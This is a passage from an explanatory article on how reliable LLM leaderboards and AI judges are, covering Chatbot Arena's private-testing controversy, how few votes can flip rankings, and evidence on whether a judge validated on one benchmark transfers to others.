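Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that the problem went well beyond one model. Its authors came from several universities, a research institute and Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed Cohere's involvement. Their data covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private tests on Chatbot Arena by collecting about 5,800 comparisons and recording how the unnamed models identified themselves. It counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could test many variants, release the best one and never publish the other scores.

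Choosing the highest of several scores tends to select a lucky one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated 20 variants and found that this raised the best score by about 50 points, though its summary box still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

These estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of variation. Suppose 50 identical models each get 3,000 votes and win half of them. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of the 50 is typically 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the average, which is close to LMArena's figure. For the best of 20 variants to be 50 points above average, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the variants must really differ or have far fewer votes.

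LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This defence is reasonable if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters. It is much less reassuring for anyone who uses the leaderboard to measure general quality, because a company with 27 variants can use them to learn what those voters like.

The researchers also tried this on the live site by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. With margins of about 20 points each, two identical models would typically score about 12 points apart. The test is good evidence that luck can move a model several places, but it is not evidence of unfair treatment. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059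 and 1,097, and chance is less likely to explain that gap.

### The operators' reply

LMArena disputed most of the paper's main claims:

| Criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing was an unstated policy | The rules had been public since March 2024 |
| Large companies got special treatment | Any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed; Cohere had tested nine models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI |
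| Testing many variants adds 100 points or more | The simulation used an arbitrary spread; the real effect is about 11 points and disappears as new votes arrive |
| The same model can get substantially different scores | The differences are within the expected statistical noise |
| Open-source models account for only 8.8% | Open models account for 40.9% once Llama, Gemma and similar models are included |
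| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard and an AI judge, not human votes |

Both sides were partly right on the first point. The 2024 LMSYS rules allowed anonymous tests with private results and let a provider withdraw a model. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, explicitly allows several variants.

The figures for open models are close when they cover the same categories. *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that have public weights but are otherwise less open. The total is 38.6%, compared with LMArena's 40.9%.

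The paper also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve the user experience. Extra appearances make a model's Bradley–Terry score more precise and give the company more prompts to learn from, but they don't automatically raise the score.

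To estimate how much those prompts help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. On Arena-Hard, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. The relative increase from the first to the last is the disputed 112%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

LMArena was right that this result doesn't measure the effect on human votes. It should still concern people who use AI judges, because Arena-Hard's main selling point is its close correlation with the Arena. A developer can more than double a score on such a benchmark without improving the model's general knowledge, although the model may really have become better at the kind of question Arena's users ask.

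Retiring models can also distort the rankings. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names. In a simulation with four models, users' prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the rest, because its early results still counted but it was never tested on the new task.

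### How few votes can change first place

Even without private testing, the order at the top can depend on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models. They removed the most influential votes and calculated the ranking again. These are the smallest removals they found that changed the top model:

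| Data | Who judged | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly affect the Bradley–Terry regression. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pushes its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. Removing both losses put that version ahead of another version of GPT-4.

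This does not make the whole leaderboard arbitrary. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost certainly leave the ranking unchanged. The two leading models were also nearly tied, so either order was defensible. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because of its expert raters and carefully written prompts. The wide differences in performance among its six models are at least as likely an explanation, since larger gaps take more votes to reverse.

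Deliberate manipulation takes more votes, but not many. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million changed the top ranks.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants. If a company releases a model after an anonymous test, the model's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. These rules directly address the Llama 4 problem and reduce the effect of lucky scores, but companies can still choose the variant that voters like best.

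Arena now gives each model a rank spread, the range of positions that the confidence intervals allow. If two models are too close for voters to separate, a judge that reverses their order hasn't made a demonstrable mistake, but the reversal still lowers Kendall's tau.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. It has found two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena estimates both effects and corrects for them, as it does for style.

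### What this means for AI judges

A judge that reproduced the leaderboard perfectly would also reproduce its voters' preferences for length and cheerfulness, and their failure to notice some errors. In July 2026, Arena announced something close to such a judge in its *Product Changelog*. Its AutoEvals rank new models using reward models, which learn from past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. The one for images learned from over 3 million Arena preference pairs. This is a sensible way to forecast a model's rank before the votes come in, but close agreement with later votes would show only that AutoEvals predict those votes well.

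A judge that departs from the votes may be better or worse than the voters. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one correct answer and one incorrect answer, and voters choose the correct one 80 times:

| | Copies the voters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with voters | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct where voters were correct (80 pairs) | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Correct where voters were wrong (20 pairs) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
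| Correct overall | 80% | 90% | 50% |

Judges A and B agree with the voters equally often, but A is more accurate than the voters and B is no better than a coin flip. A researcher could tell them apart by having a specialist check the 30 pairs on which each judge disagrees with the voters. The specialist would find that A is right on 20 of its 30 pairs and B is right on none. Checking only the disagreements would miss the 20 pairs on which B and the voters made the same mistake.

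## Whether a judge validated on one benchmark is valid on another

Researchers often trust a judge's scores on a new benchmark because the judge agreed with human raters on a well-known one. This trust is justified only if the judge is about as accurate on the new items as on the old ones and the new task requires the same kind of judgment. Even then, the published agreement figure may not apply to the new benchmark.

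### When kappa changes but the judge doesn't

Suppose a judge looks for harmful responses. On any dataset, it flags 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It always agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, but its kappa depends on how common harmful responses are:

| Harmful responses | Agreement | Kappa | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
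| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 | 69% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 8% |

In the 5% row, 1,000 responses include 50 harmful ones. The judge flags 45 of these and 95 harmless ones, or 14% of all responses. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.824, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or 0.43.

A company might validate this judge on a balanced test set and then run it on real conversations, where 5% of responses are harmful. The judge would be as accurate as before on both harmful and harmless responses, but two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. To keep a kappa of 0.80 with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 98%.

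Sensitivity and specificity are better than kappa for comparing a judge's accuracy across datasets because they don't depend directly on how common a label is. A researcher can use their values from one dataset to predict kappa at the label frequency of a new one. If the actual kappa is well below the prediction, the judge is probably less accurate on the new dataset, perhaps because its harmful responses are subtler.

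Correlations have a similar weakness, which comes from the spread of the scores. If a judge's score is the human score plus a random error, the correlation is:

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

If a judge's errors are uncorrelated with the human scores and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the judge's correlation with the human scores is 0.89 when those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 0.51 when their standard deviation is 3. A judge of translations could therefore lose much of its correlation just because newer translation systems are closer in quality.

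### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues tested transfer directly. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 models from nine providers as judges on three benchmarks, using a single comparison prompt, and collected about 541,000 judgments. The benchmarks differ in what makes a verdict right:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human votes for one answer, the other or a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.
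- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs from earlier datasets on chat, safety and reasoning, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued in *JudgeBench* that crowd preferences are a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. To build the benchmark, they took questions with known answers in mathematics, coding, logic and college subjects, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. Both answers come from the same model, so a judge can't rely much on differences in style.

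These are the kappas and ranks of seven of the 21 judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
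| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20th) | 0.271 (21st) | 0.679 (19th) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21st) | 0.372 (16th) | 0.798 (15th) |

All 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, but their scores on JudgeBench range from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench, yet it is one of the worst judges in the study for checking mathematics or code.

Across 21 judges, the published ranks give a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench (95% interval roughly 0.74 to 0.95), 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench, and 0.50 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench (roughly 0.09 to 0.77). The order of the judges therefore carried over well between JudgeBench and RewardBench but poorly from MT-Bench to either. One likely reason is that RewardBench, like JudgeBench, contains many pairs of correct and faulty mathematics or code, so its labels have more in common with JudgeBench's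 than with MT-Bench's votes for a preferred answer.

Some of the reshuffling is noise. On MT-Bench, the kappas of the 5th- and 17th-place judges differ by only 0.035, and each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.03, so MiniMax M2.7's rise of 12 places is less meaningful than it sounds. Noise is a less likely explanation for Llama's fall. DeepSeek V3.2 led it by only 0.021 on MT-Bench but by 0.262 on JudgeBench, where Llama's margin of error is about 0.10.

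Real progress can also fail to show up on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on it, so a developer looking only at these results would have no reason to prefer the newest model. On JudgeBench, their kappas are 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

Repeatability carried over from MT-Bench to JudgeBench better than resistance to position bias did. The two repeatable but biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988 on MT-Bench, and 0.979 and 0.915 on JudgeBench. But the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places rose from 19% to 37% for Qwen, from 12% to 22% for Gemini, and from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, while it fell from 4% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. A position test on easy pairs may therefore miss a bias that appears when the judge finds the choice difficult.

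All of these results come from one prompt, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or restricted where possible. A judge that reasons at length before judging might rank differently.

### Ties and the reported gap

Norman and colleagues also emphasise that percentage agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. They call this kappa deflation and attribute it to chance agreement. They write that an agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

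Chance correction alone can't produce that gap, since 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common labels and about 0.78 with three. The gap probably arises because the percentage excludes comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to use all three labels.

If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 means that the judge and the humans agreed on about 65% of all votes, close to the 66% Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties. Of the 37-point drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48, about 20 points would then come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance.

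The gap between agreement and kappa is smaller on the other benchmarks, averaging 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The judges' accuracy explains most of this, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to less balanced labels. When two labels are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement, minus 1, so the gap equals the share of wrong verdicts. The judges were wrong on about 21% of JudgeBench and 9% of RewardBench.

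MT-Bench and JudgeBench differ in the number of labels and in how noisy those labels are, since an MT-Bench label is one person's vote. A rise from 0.48 on MT-Bench to 0.88 on JudgeBench therefore doesn't show that a judge is better at checking facts than at predicting preferences. Comparing the judges' rankings is safer, because all the judges were scored against the same labels within each benchmark. Llama's rank also falls when agreement is measured as a percentage, from 7th to 19th.

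### The same task with different items

A judge can fail to transfer even when the task keeps its name. The 20 datasets behind *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* form a collection called JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench despite the name. GPT-4o's kappa on the datasets with categories ranged from −0.24 to 0.84, with an average of 0.28. Several tasks appear more than once with different items:

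| Task and statistic | Items | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction (kappa) | Ordinary pairs | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| | Pairs designed to mislead the judge | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Quality of reasoning steps (kappa) | School mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| | Everyday situations | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| English–German translation (Spearman's rho) | 2020 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| | 2023 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

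The two judges look fairly similar on ordinary instruction pairs, but Mixtral is hardly better than chance on the misleading ones. The drop in correlation on translation may be partly because the translations varied less in quality, or because people rated them differently.

Disagreement among people doesn't explain all the variation. A single rater's estimated agreement with the combined human label gives a rough target for a judge. GPT-4o nearly reached this target on the factual consistency of summaries, with agreement of 0.72 against a target of 0.74, but on one set of yes/no ratings of chat replies its agreement was 0.05 against a target of 0.58.

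On graded scales, all the models correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts, so a test against crowd workers may overstate how well a judge will match specialists. The models also matched human ratings better on text written by people than on text generated by machines, which is what most AI judges assess.

These models are from 2024, so the absolute figures are out of date. The researchers also replaced unusable answers with random ones, which lowered some scores on safety and medical topics. The dataset still mattered in 2026, when it was the main factor in whether a model passed AltRA-Test.

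A judge's measured accuracy can depend even on which model wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs by the same procedure, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers instead of GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The procedure selects questions that are hard for the model writing the answers, so in the second set Claude was judging answers to questions on which it was unreliable.

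When the models answered the JudgeBench questions themselves, GPT-4o got 54.6% right and Claude 64.6%, almost the same as their accuracies as judges. A judge that does well on one set of questions may therefore do badly on another set that it can't answer. The match is looser within subjects, though. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but picked the correct solution only 64% of the time, so a model that can solve a problem may still judge answers to it badly.

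A judge's agreement with people can fall when only the criterion changes. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture on three criteria. The average correlation between a model and a person was 0.418 for the quality of the answer, which is 88% of the correlation between people. On two more subjective criteria, it was 0.207 and 0.239, or 58% and 66% of the correlation between people. A good result for quality was therefore weak support for using the same judges on the other two criteria.

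### Checking citations across four datasets

Some researchers who have no human labels for a new dataset use a second model to confirm the first model's verdicts. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested this on attribution, which is whether a cited source supports a sentence in an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 sentences, 40 from each of four datasets with human labels.

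Opus and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the humans. On AttributedQA, which has short factual claims, Opus was right on 93% of the sentences and GPT-5.4 on 88%, but on ExpertQA they were right on only 58% and 63%. The sample is small, at 40 sentences per dataset, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Opus's 95% intervals, roughly 80% to 97% on AttributedQA and 42% to 71% on ExpertQA, do not overlap.

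On a third dataset, the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.90 but diverged from the human labels. Two models may both apply a stricter or looser standard of "support" than the annotators did, so their agreement can't show that a judge validated on one benchmark is valid on another. The human labels may also be wrong, particularly on ExpertQA, where eight automatic scoring methods also did poorly.

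Ding and colleagues tested whether those eight methods, which are cheaper than an AI judge, perform consistently across datasets. They measured each method's AUROC, the probability that it scores a supported sentence higher than an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. One model trained to recognise when a text implies a statement scored 0.90 on AttributedQA, the best of the eight, but 0.53 on LFQA, a dataset of long answers. A text-similarity measure scored only 0.69 on AttributedQA but 0.91 on LFQA.

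Choosing a method by its average over several benchmarks did not reliably find the best one for a new benchmark. The researchers picked the method with the best average on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, doing this for each dataset in turn. The chosen method scored on average 0.17 below the best one for that dataset. Always using MiniCheck, a model built for this kind of fact-checking, reduced the gap to 0.04.

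In the same experiment, Opus 4.8 gave each sentence a score from 0 to 1, and its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 across the four datasets, so it never fell to chance. Even after the researchers gave a neutral score to the 15% of sentences that had no valid score, the lowest figure was 0.71. A capable judge may be a safer default than a specialised metric, but with a range this wide, its performance on a new dataset is still uncertain.

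### Published figures in healthcare

A researcher might look instead at many validation studies in the same field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies and gives kappas between judges and experts for ten of them. These range from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78, but a new medical judge's kappa may not be near that median.

But ten studies out of 134 are unlikely to be a random selection. A team that gets a low kappa may rewrite the prompt, report a more flattering statistic or give up on the judge. Suppose kappas across all such projects are spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.90, and only teams with at least 0.60 publish theirs. The published average would be 0.75, while the average across all projects would be 0.60. The review doesn't test for this kind of selection, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is.

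The range also depends on which result represents each study. In one of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form and 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. The review counts the 0.78. Including the 0.24 would widen the range to 0.24–0.88. The altered concepts may be closer to the errors that a hospital wants a judge to catch.

Measured agreement depends just as much on how a study defines the reference label. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Another matched the human labels 80% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.59 because one rating was much more common than the others. The review therefore does not combine the studies into a single estimate, and it warns that a judge that does well in one hospital may not do so in another with different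 patients, records or local policies.

### New versions and new prompts

A judge can change under the same name because providers update their models, sometimes without notice, and developers edit prompts. Many teams also replace a judge with a newer or larger model and assume that the original validation still holds because the new model is better.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested that assumption with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They used four datasets with human or other reference labels. The smallest and largest Qwen3 models compare as follows:

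| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 46% | 68% | GLM-5.1, 90% |
| Chatbot Arena (user votes) | 63% | 69% | mimo-v2-pro, 74% |
| PandaLM (general preferences) | 78% | 77% | MiniMax-M2.7, 86% |
| Judge's Verdict (scoring single answers) | 60% | 53% | GLM-5.1, 68% |

Making the judge almost 20 times larger helped a great deal on LLMBar but not at all on PandaLM. The apparent decline on Judge's Verdict is within the margin of error because that test had only 200 items.

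The researchers also compared each version with the next on the same items, for a total of 18 comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a reliable difference, both between the 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3, and none of the MiniMax updates did.

Equal accuracy would not make the MiniMax versions interchangeable. Suppose an old and a new judge are each right on 850 of 1,000 items, but the new one corrects 60 of the old one's mistakes and makes 60 new ones. Their verdicts differ on 120 items, and the ranking may change if most of the new mistakes hurt one company's model.

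Changing the judge often affects scores more than rankings. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, had several other models re-mark the work of 12 systems. Some judges were stricter than others, which changed how many solutions reached the pass mark of 50 out of 100, but the order of the systems stayed the same. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the study of European Court of Human Rights cases, changing the judge also altered the scores but not the ranking of the settings tested.

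A stable ranking is some reassurance to a developer who only wants to know which system is best, but not to one who tracks a pass rate over time, because a jump in the rate may come from the judge rather than the system. A stable ranking can also be wrong. BenGER's main judge had a kappa of 0.40 with human graders on whether model-written solutions should pass, based on only 15 solutions.

A judge's measured accuracy can also change with the prompt. When Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, it was right on 50.9% of pairs with a short prompt that asked only for a choice, and on 56.6% with one that had it write its own answer first. They showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong. Norman and colleagues later reported 66.7% for GPT-4o on the same 350 pairs, but they used one verdict per pair. Reports of GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench therefore need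 to include the prompt and the scoring rule.

### What makes transfer more likely

Reusing a judge is most justified when the new items resemble the old ones in topic, language, difficulty and the models that wrote them, when similar people would have rated them by the same criterion, and when each label is about as common as it was in the old set. A company that validated a politeness judge on last month's customer-service replies has good grounds for using it on this month's, but much weaker grounds if it has since replaced the chatbot or expanded into another country. One study in the healthcare review found that judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

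Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. This would have caught the problem with Llama 3.3 70B, so it is a sensible way to shortlist judges. But a second public benchmark still doesn't use data from the task at hand, and in the attribution audit, good results on three datasets did not reliably predict results on the fourth. Ding and colleagues recommend using human labels from the task itself, as does JUDGE-BENCH.

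*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) shows what such a check can look like. Five experts labelled a sample of the benchmark's own outputs, and the researchers reported each criterion separately:

| Criterion | Judge and combined human label (kappa) | Pairs of humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure (five levels, weighted) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

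For structure, the judge matched the experts' combined score exactly on only 67% of the 135 examples but was within one level on 98.5%. This supports relying on its average scores more than on its exact score for a single output. The comparison favours the judge slightly because a combined label is less erratic than one person's. Still, it is far better evidence of how the judge performs on this benchmark than any MT-Bench result would be.

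A local sample can be small if it only has to detect a serious failure. Suppose a judge agreed with people on 90% of items in a published study. If it agrees on 78 of 100 local items, the 95% confidence interval is 69% to 85%, so the published figure doesn't apply. If it agrees on 42 of 50, the interval is 71% to 92%, so agreement could be as high as in the study or much lower.

Validating a judge on rare labels takes more work. If 5% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about five, and a judge that catches all five could still have a true sensitivity as low as 55%. The researcher should add known harmful examples to measure sensitivity and use the random sample to estimate how often the judge raises false alarms.

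Keeping the labelled sample lets a team retest the judge on the same items, within minutes and at little cost, whenever the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt. The team can then check which verdicts changed as well as the total. The sample needs updating when the chatbot's answers change or, in a field like medicine, when new guidelines make the old labels wrong.

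## When agreement does not show that the intended quality is measured

Human labels from the task itself show how well a judge agrees with the raters, but not whether the raters measured the right thing. If a company wants accurate answers but its raters reward confident ones, a judge that matches the raters perfectly will also reward confidence.

Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the published evidence for AI judges is weakened because researchers have seldom shown that the human ratings they rely on are valid. Agreement with those ratings is only convergent evidence. Some researchers reuse benchmarks built for other tasks, and others are unclear about what expertise their raters need.

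Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the ratings. Let *r*_JH be the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings, and *r*_HQ the correlation between the ratings and the intended quality. The judge's own correlation with that quality must then lie in this range:

*r*_JH × *r*_HQ ± √((1 − *r*_JH²)(1 − *r*_HQ²))

Suppose the judge's correlation with human ratings, *r*_JH, is 0.80. If the ratings' correlation with the intended quality, *r*_HQ, is 0.95, the judge's correlation with that quality is between 0.57 and 0.95. If *r*_HQ is only 0.60, the judge's correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The judge could therefore be useless or far better than the raters, and we can't tell which from the 0.80.

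### Other types of validity

Chehbouni and colleagues take their list of validity types from Jacobs and Wallach, who applied ideas from the social sciences to computer systems. The weakest type is face validity, which means only that the scores look plausible. AI judges have high face validity because they can write a fluent explanation even for a wrong verdict.

A measure has content validity if it covers all the relevant parts of the construct. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues complain that safety evaluations often reduce harm to a choice between "harmful" and "harmless". Even a judge that always chose correctly would give a cruel joke and instructions for making a weapon the same label.

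Discriminant validity requires that scores do not track some other quality in place of the intended one. The 2025 paper cites an experiment in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless, which means the judge's scores partly reflected politeness.

Scores have predictive validity if they predict outcomes that should follow from the quality being measured. If a judge rates one coding assistant above another, the higher-rated assistant's programs should fail less often. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that this holds when developers also use judges in training. Judges tend to give higher scores to models trained on data from a model related to the judge, a problem known as preference leakage, so a developer could raise a model's score without making it better at the task.

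Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores. For example, automated moderation tools have shown bias against Black and queer online communities. A judge could match raters on 95% of all posts and still remove far too many harmless posts from one community. Chehbouni and colleagues also count the income that crowd workers lose when judges replace them. That cost is real, but it doesn't affect whether the scores are accurate.

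### A judge that counted the wrong thing

In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) describes a failure of discriminant validity in his own research. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and he gave the booking agent the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, while in others each agent saw everything its teammates wrote. He then instructed GPT-4o mini to count every statement in the outputs that was incompatible with any of six facts about the trip.

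The average share of contradicted facts was 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with them. This increase doesn't necessarily show that the booking agent's error spread to its teammates, because an agent can mention the wrong city while correctly reporting the error. For example, the planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona.

Rodrigues had three judges from different companies label the outputs again, this time separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. Sharing messages still raised the score by 0.20 when he counted every mention of a wrong value, but the change was −0.02 when he counted only assertions, with a 95% interval that included zero. Of 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the error, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it. He withdrew an earlier paper's claim that messages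 had spread the error.

Human raters with the original instructions would probably have flagged the same sentences as GPT-4o mini, so agreement would have been high and the judge would have passed a validation study. The new labels also come from AI judges, and human checks are still pending, so the exact figures could change. But readers can easily verify the distinction between asserting and reporting a claim by reading the examples.

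### When human judgement is the construct

The argument against relying on human ratings does not apply when human judgement is what the researcher wants to measure. If a company wants to know which of two replies its customers will prefer, agreement between the judge and a representative sample of customers is direct evidence that the judge works.

This reply is convincing for preferences and for qualities such as humour, which depend on how people react. It fails for factual correctness, because votes don't change what a drug does to blood pressure. Helpfulness is in between. A user can tell at once whether an answer is clear, but may learn only months later that its financial advice was bad.

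What counts as a bias also depends on what the judge is meant to measure. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases. If those raters preferred long answers, a judge meant to predict their preferences needs to reproduce that tendency, but it would be a defect in a judge meant to assess correctness.

### Does the verdict change when the quality does?

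One way to test a judge without relying on its overall agreement with people is to edit a text and see what happens to the verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the quality unchanged, and it should change when an edit alters the quality:

*S* = share of quality-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

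*R* = share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes

A judge needs both a high *S* and a high *R*. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, and these scores are reversed for a judge that changes its verdict after every edit. Most research on judge bias has measured only *S*, for example by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the format changes.

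The intended quality was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In the claim "The drug may reduce headaches in adults", changing "adults" to "adults and children" widens the scope, and deleting "may" makes the claim stronger. Either edit could turn a justified claim into an exaggerated one. Moving "in adults" to the start of the sentence should not affect whether the claim is exaggerated.

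Three people labelled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the quality and 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it. Seven AI judges, tested across four domains, then changed their verdicts this often:

| Edit | Average share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| **Wider scope** | |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
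| Extension to another field | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general rule | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| **Stronger claim** | |
| Conditions removed | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| **No change in quality** | |
| Different word order | 8.4% |
| More or less formal wording | 5.3% |
| Different formatting | 2.9% |

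*S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest *R*, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. When the judges graded the same text again, Llama was one of the most repeatable and Claude was the least repeatable.

The gap between 0.945 and 0.319 partly reflects the choice of cutoff. The researchers asked each judge for a grade and used their own cutoff to turn grades into verdicts. They compared the judges at cutoffs where *S* was at least 0.90, which guaranteed a high *S*. A looser cutoff would have raised *R* and lowered *S*. The judges also responded almost six times as often to changes in quality as to harmless edits, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to the intended quality.

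The 0.945 also does not cover the best-known bias of AI judges, a preference for longer answers. The researchers planned two kinds of edit that added length, but dropped both because the annotators could not agree on whether the edits left the claim unchanged. The remaining controls covered only word order, formality and formatting.

It is also unclear how well people would do on the same test. The annotators saw both versions side by side, while the judges graded one sentence at a time. A person grading the sentences separately might also overlook a missing "may". A judge could also detect that a claim had become stronger but not change the grade enough to cross the cutoff.

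The result is therefore good evidence that these seven judges often miss exaggeration in scientific claims, but weak evidence about judges of politeness or coding. It is also weak evidence about the strongest current models, because most of the seven were small or inexpensive. The difference between scope and strength is more tentative. *R* averaged 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, and it was higher for scope with all seven judges, but only by 0.003 for Llama. The paper's abstract also says that instructions to be accurate affect scope and strength in opposite ways, but the researchers had not yet measured this.

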